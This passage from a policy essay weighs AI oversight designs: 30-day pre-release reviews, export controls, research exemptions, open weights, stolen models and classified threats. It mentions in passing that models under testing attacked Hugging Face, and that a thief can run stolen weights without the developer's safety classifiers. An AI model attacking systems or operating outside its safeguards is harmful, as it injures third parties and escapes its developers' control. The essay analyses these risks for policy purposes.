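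The most contentious part is a mandatory 30-day review before every frontier release. It would cause much of the delay that systemic-risk rules are supposed to avoid, although Rasser expects it to overlap with tests that developers already run. He argues that officials could check an urgent claim in 72 hours because they would already know the model from this review. If the review were removed, 72 hours would probably be too short.

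OpenAI's own proposal from June offers a way around this: the testing centre would have to evaluate each model but could not block its release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. This is true, but any system would have this problem. Allowing release at the deadline exposes the public to the risk of an unfinished review, while holding the model back makes customers wait. For hosted models, which a developer can still fix or withdraw, release after the deadline seems the better default.

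Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also supports a mandatory review, on the grounds that unpredictable decisions slow innovation and, if politics influences them, might let more dangerous models reach the market. But a review law would not prevent another order like June's if the Commerce Department could still use export controls as it liked. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes holding export directives to the same legal standards as the rest of AI oversight. This may be the most important detail in the design, because otherwise officials who find the review inconvenient will be able to use export controls as a faster alternative.

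In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments first hire experts, gather information and prepare legal powers, and delay strict rules until the need for them is clear. They warned in April that an unprepared government might regulate incompetently and harm industry without helping the public. The export order two months later largely fits that warning. Winter and Bullock expect their proposed preparations to burden AI companies only negligibly, but that depends on how officials later use the powers, since a well-staffed agency could enforce a bad order more effectively than a weak agency could.

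### Protecting research

University laboratories and company experiments could be exempt from filings and approval before release, much as they are under the EU's AI Act. The exemption should not cover requirements for security or for reporting serious incidents, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were only being tested.

When officials restrict a model already on sale, they could keep access open for vetted outside researchers. Some of these researchers will be looking for the flaw that caused the restriction, and stopping them would be self-defeating.

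Rules on publishing weights also raise a free speech question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. An AI law with clear standards, a firm deadline and court review would meet the main objections of the *Bernstein* majority. It would also be more predictable for companies that have no interest in free speech.

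### A small developer with a dangerous model

The start-up's 70-billion-parameter model might be able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, even though it falls below both compute thresholds and the company spends far less than $1 billion a year. Only a capability test would reveal this ability, and the start-up might prefer not to run one.

The government could offer small developers a free, short test for a few extreme dangers, and protect employees and outside researchers who report a problem. The emergency power could then apply to a company of any size, but only after a test had confirmed the danger. This would leave thousands of harmless start-ups alone, but it would still miss a developer who avoided the test and whose employees said nothing.

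The start-up's plans for the weights also matter. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, all four of Rasser's responses are available, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce any of those responses. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right points. The surest of these is presumably before publication. A short compulsory delay is therefore easier to justify for open weights with a confirmed dangerous ability than for a hosted model.

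Even this would fail if many small developers could build such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments might then consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt the limits would work without close international cooperation. They put more trust in making infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. Blocking defenders' access to those models would then be especially harmful.

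### A stolen model

The usual remedies do not work once someone has stolen a model's weights. Withdrawing the model from sale deprives customers of it but does not stop the thief from using it. Fixing the safeguards does not help either, because the developer's classifiers are separate systems and the thief can run the model without them.

Almost all the useful work has to happen before a model is stolen. Systemic-risk rules can require this work, as the EU does by asking developers to plan for a team of professional attackers. A rule for companies may be better suited to this than a rule for models, since it can also cover background checks and stolen research methods. After a theft, the developer's main duty should be to tell the government quickly, so that security agencies can look for the copy and warn the organisations it might be used against.

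Security agencies are hard to replace here. A systemic-risk regulator can fine the developer for protecting the model's weights poorly, but it cannot find a copy on a server in another country. The costs to commerce can still be small, because the controls fall on a few employees and data centres, and ordinary customers never need the weights.

### A threat that officials cannot disclose

An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign group is about to use a model for a particular attack but be unable to say so without exposing its source. A rule requiring officials to publish all their evidence would force them to choose between protecting the source and protecting the potential victims.

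Courts have a partial answer. Judge Collyer first issued her MetLife opinion under seal so that confidential material could be removed, and the public could read her reasoning later. That case involved business secrets rather than intelligence, but the same method can work for both. Rasser would require unclassified findings and allow classified assessments alongside them. The public might learn that a model posed a risk to power stations and how long the restriction would last, while a judge read the rest in private.

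The developer needs to know more than the public does. Anthropic was able to train a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report because it knew what the technique was. If officials had kept the technique secret from the company too, it could not have fixed the flaw, and the restriction might have lasted much longer. The agency could instead brief a few of the company's engineers and lawyers who have security clearances.

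Some evidence may be too sensitive even for them. A judge would then hear only the government's side, and judges tend to defer to security agencies on such matters. An order based on evidence the developer cannot see should therefore expire sooner than others, perhaps after a week, unless officials return to the judge and show that the threat still exists.
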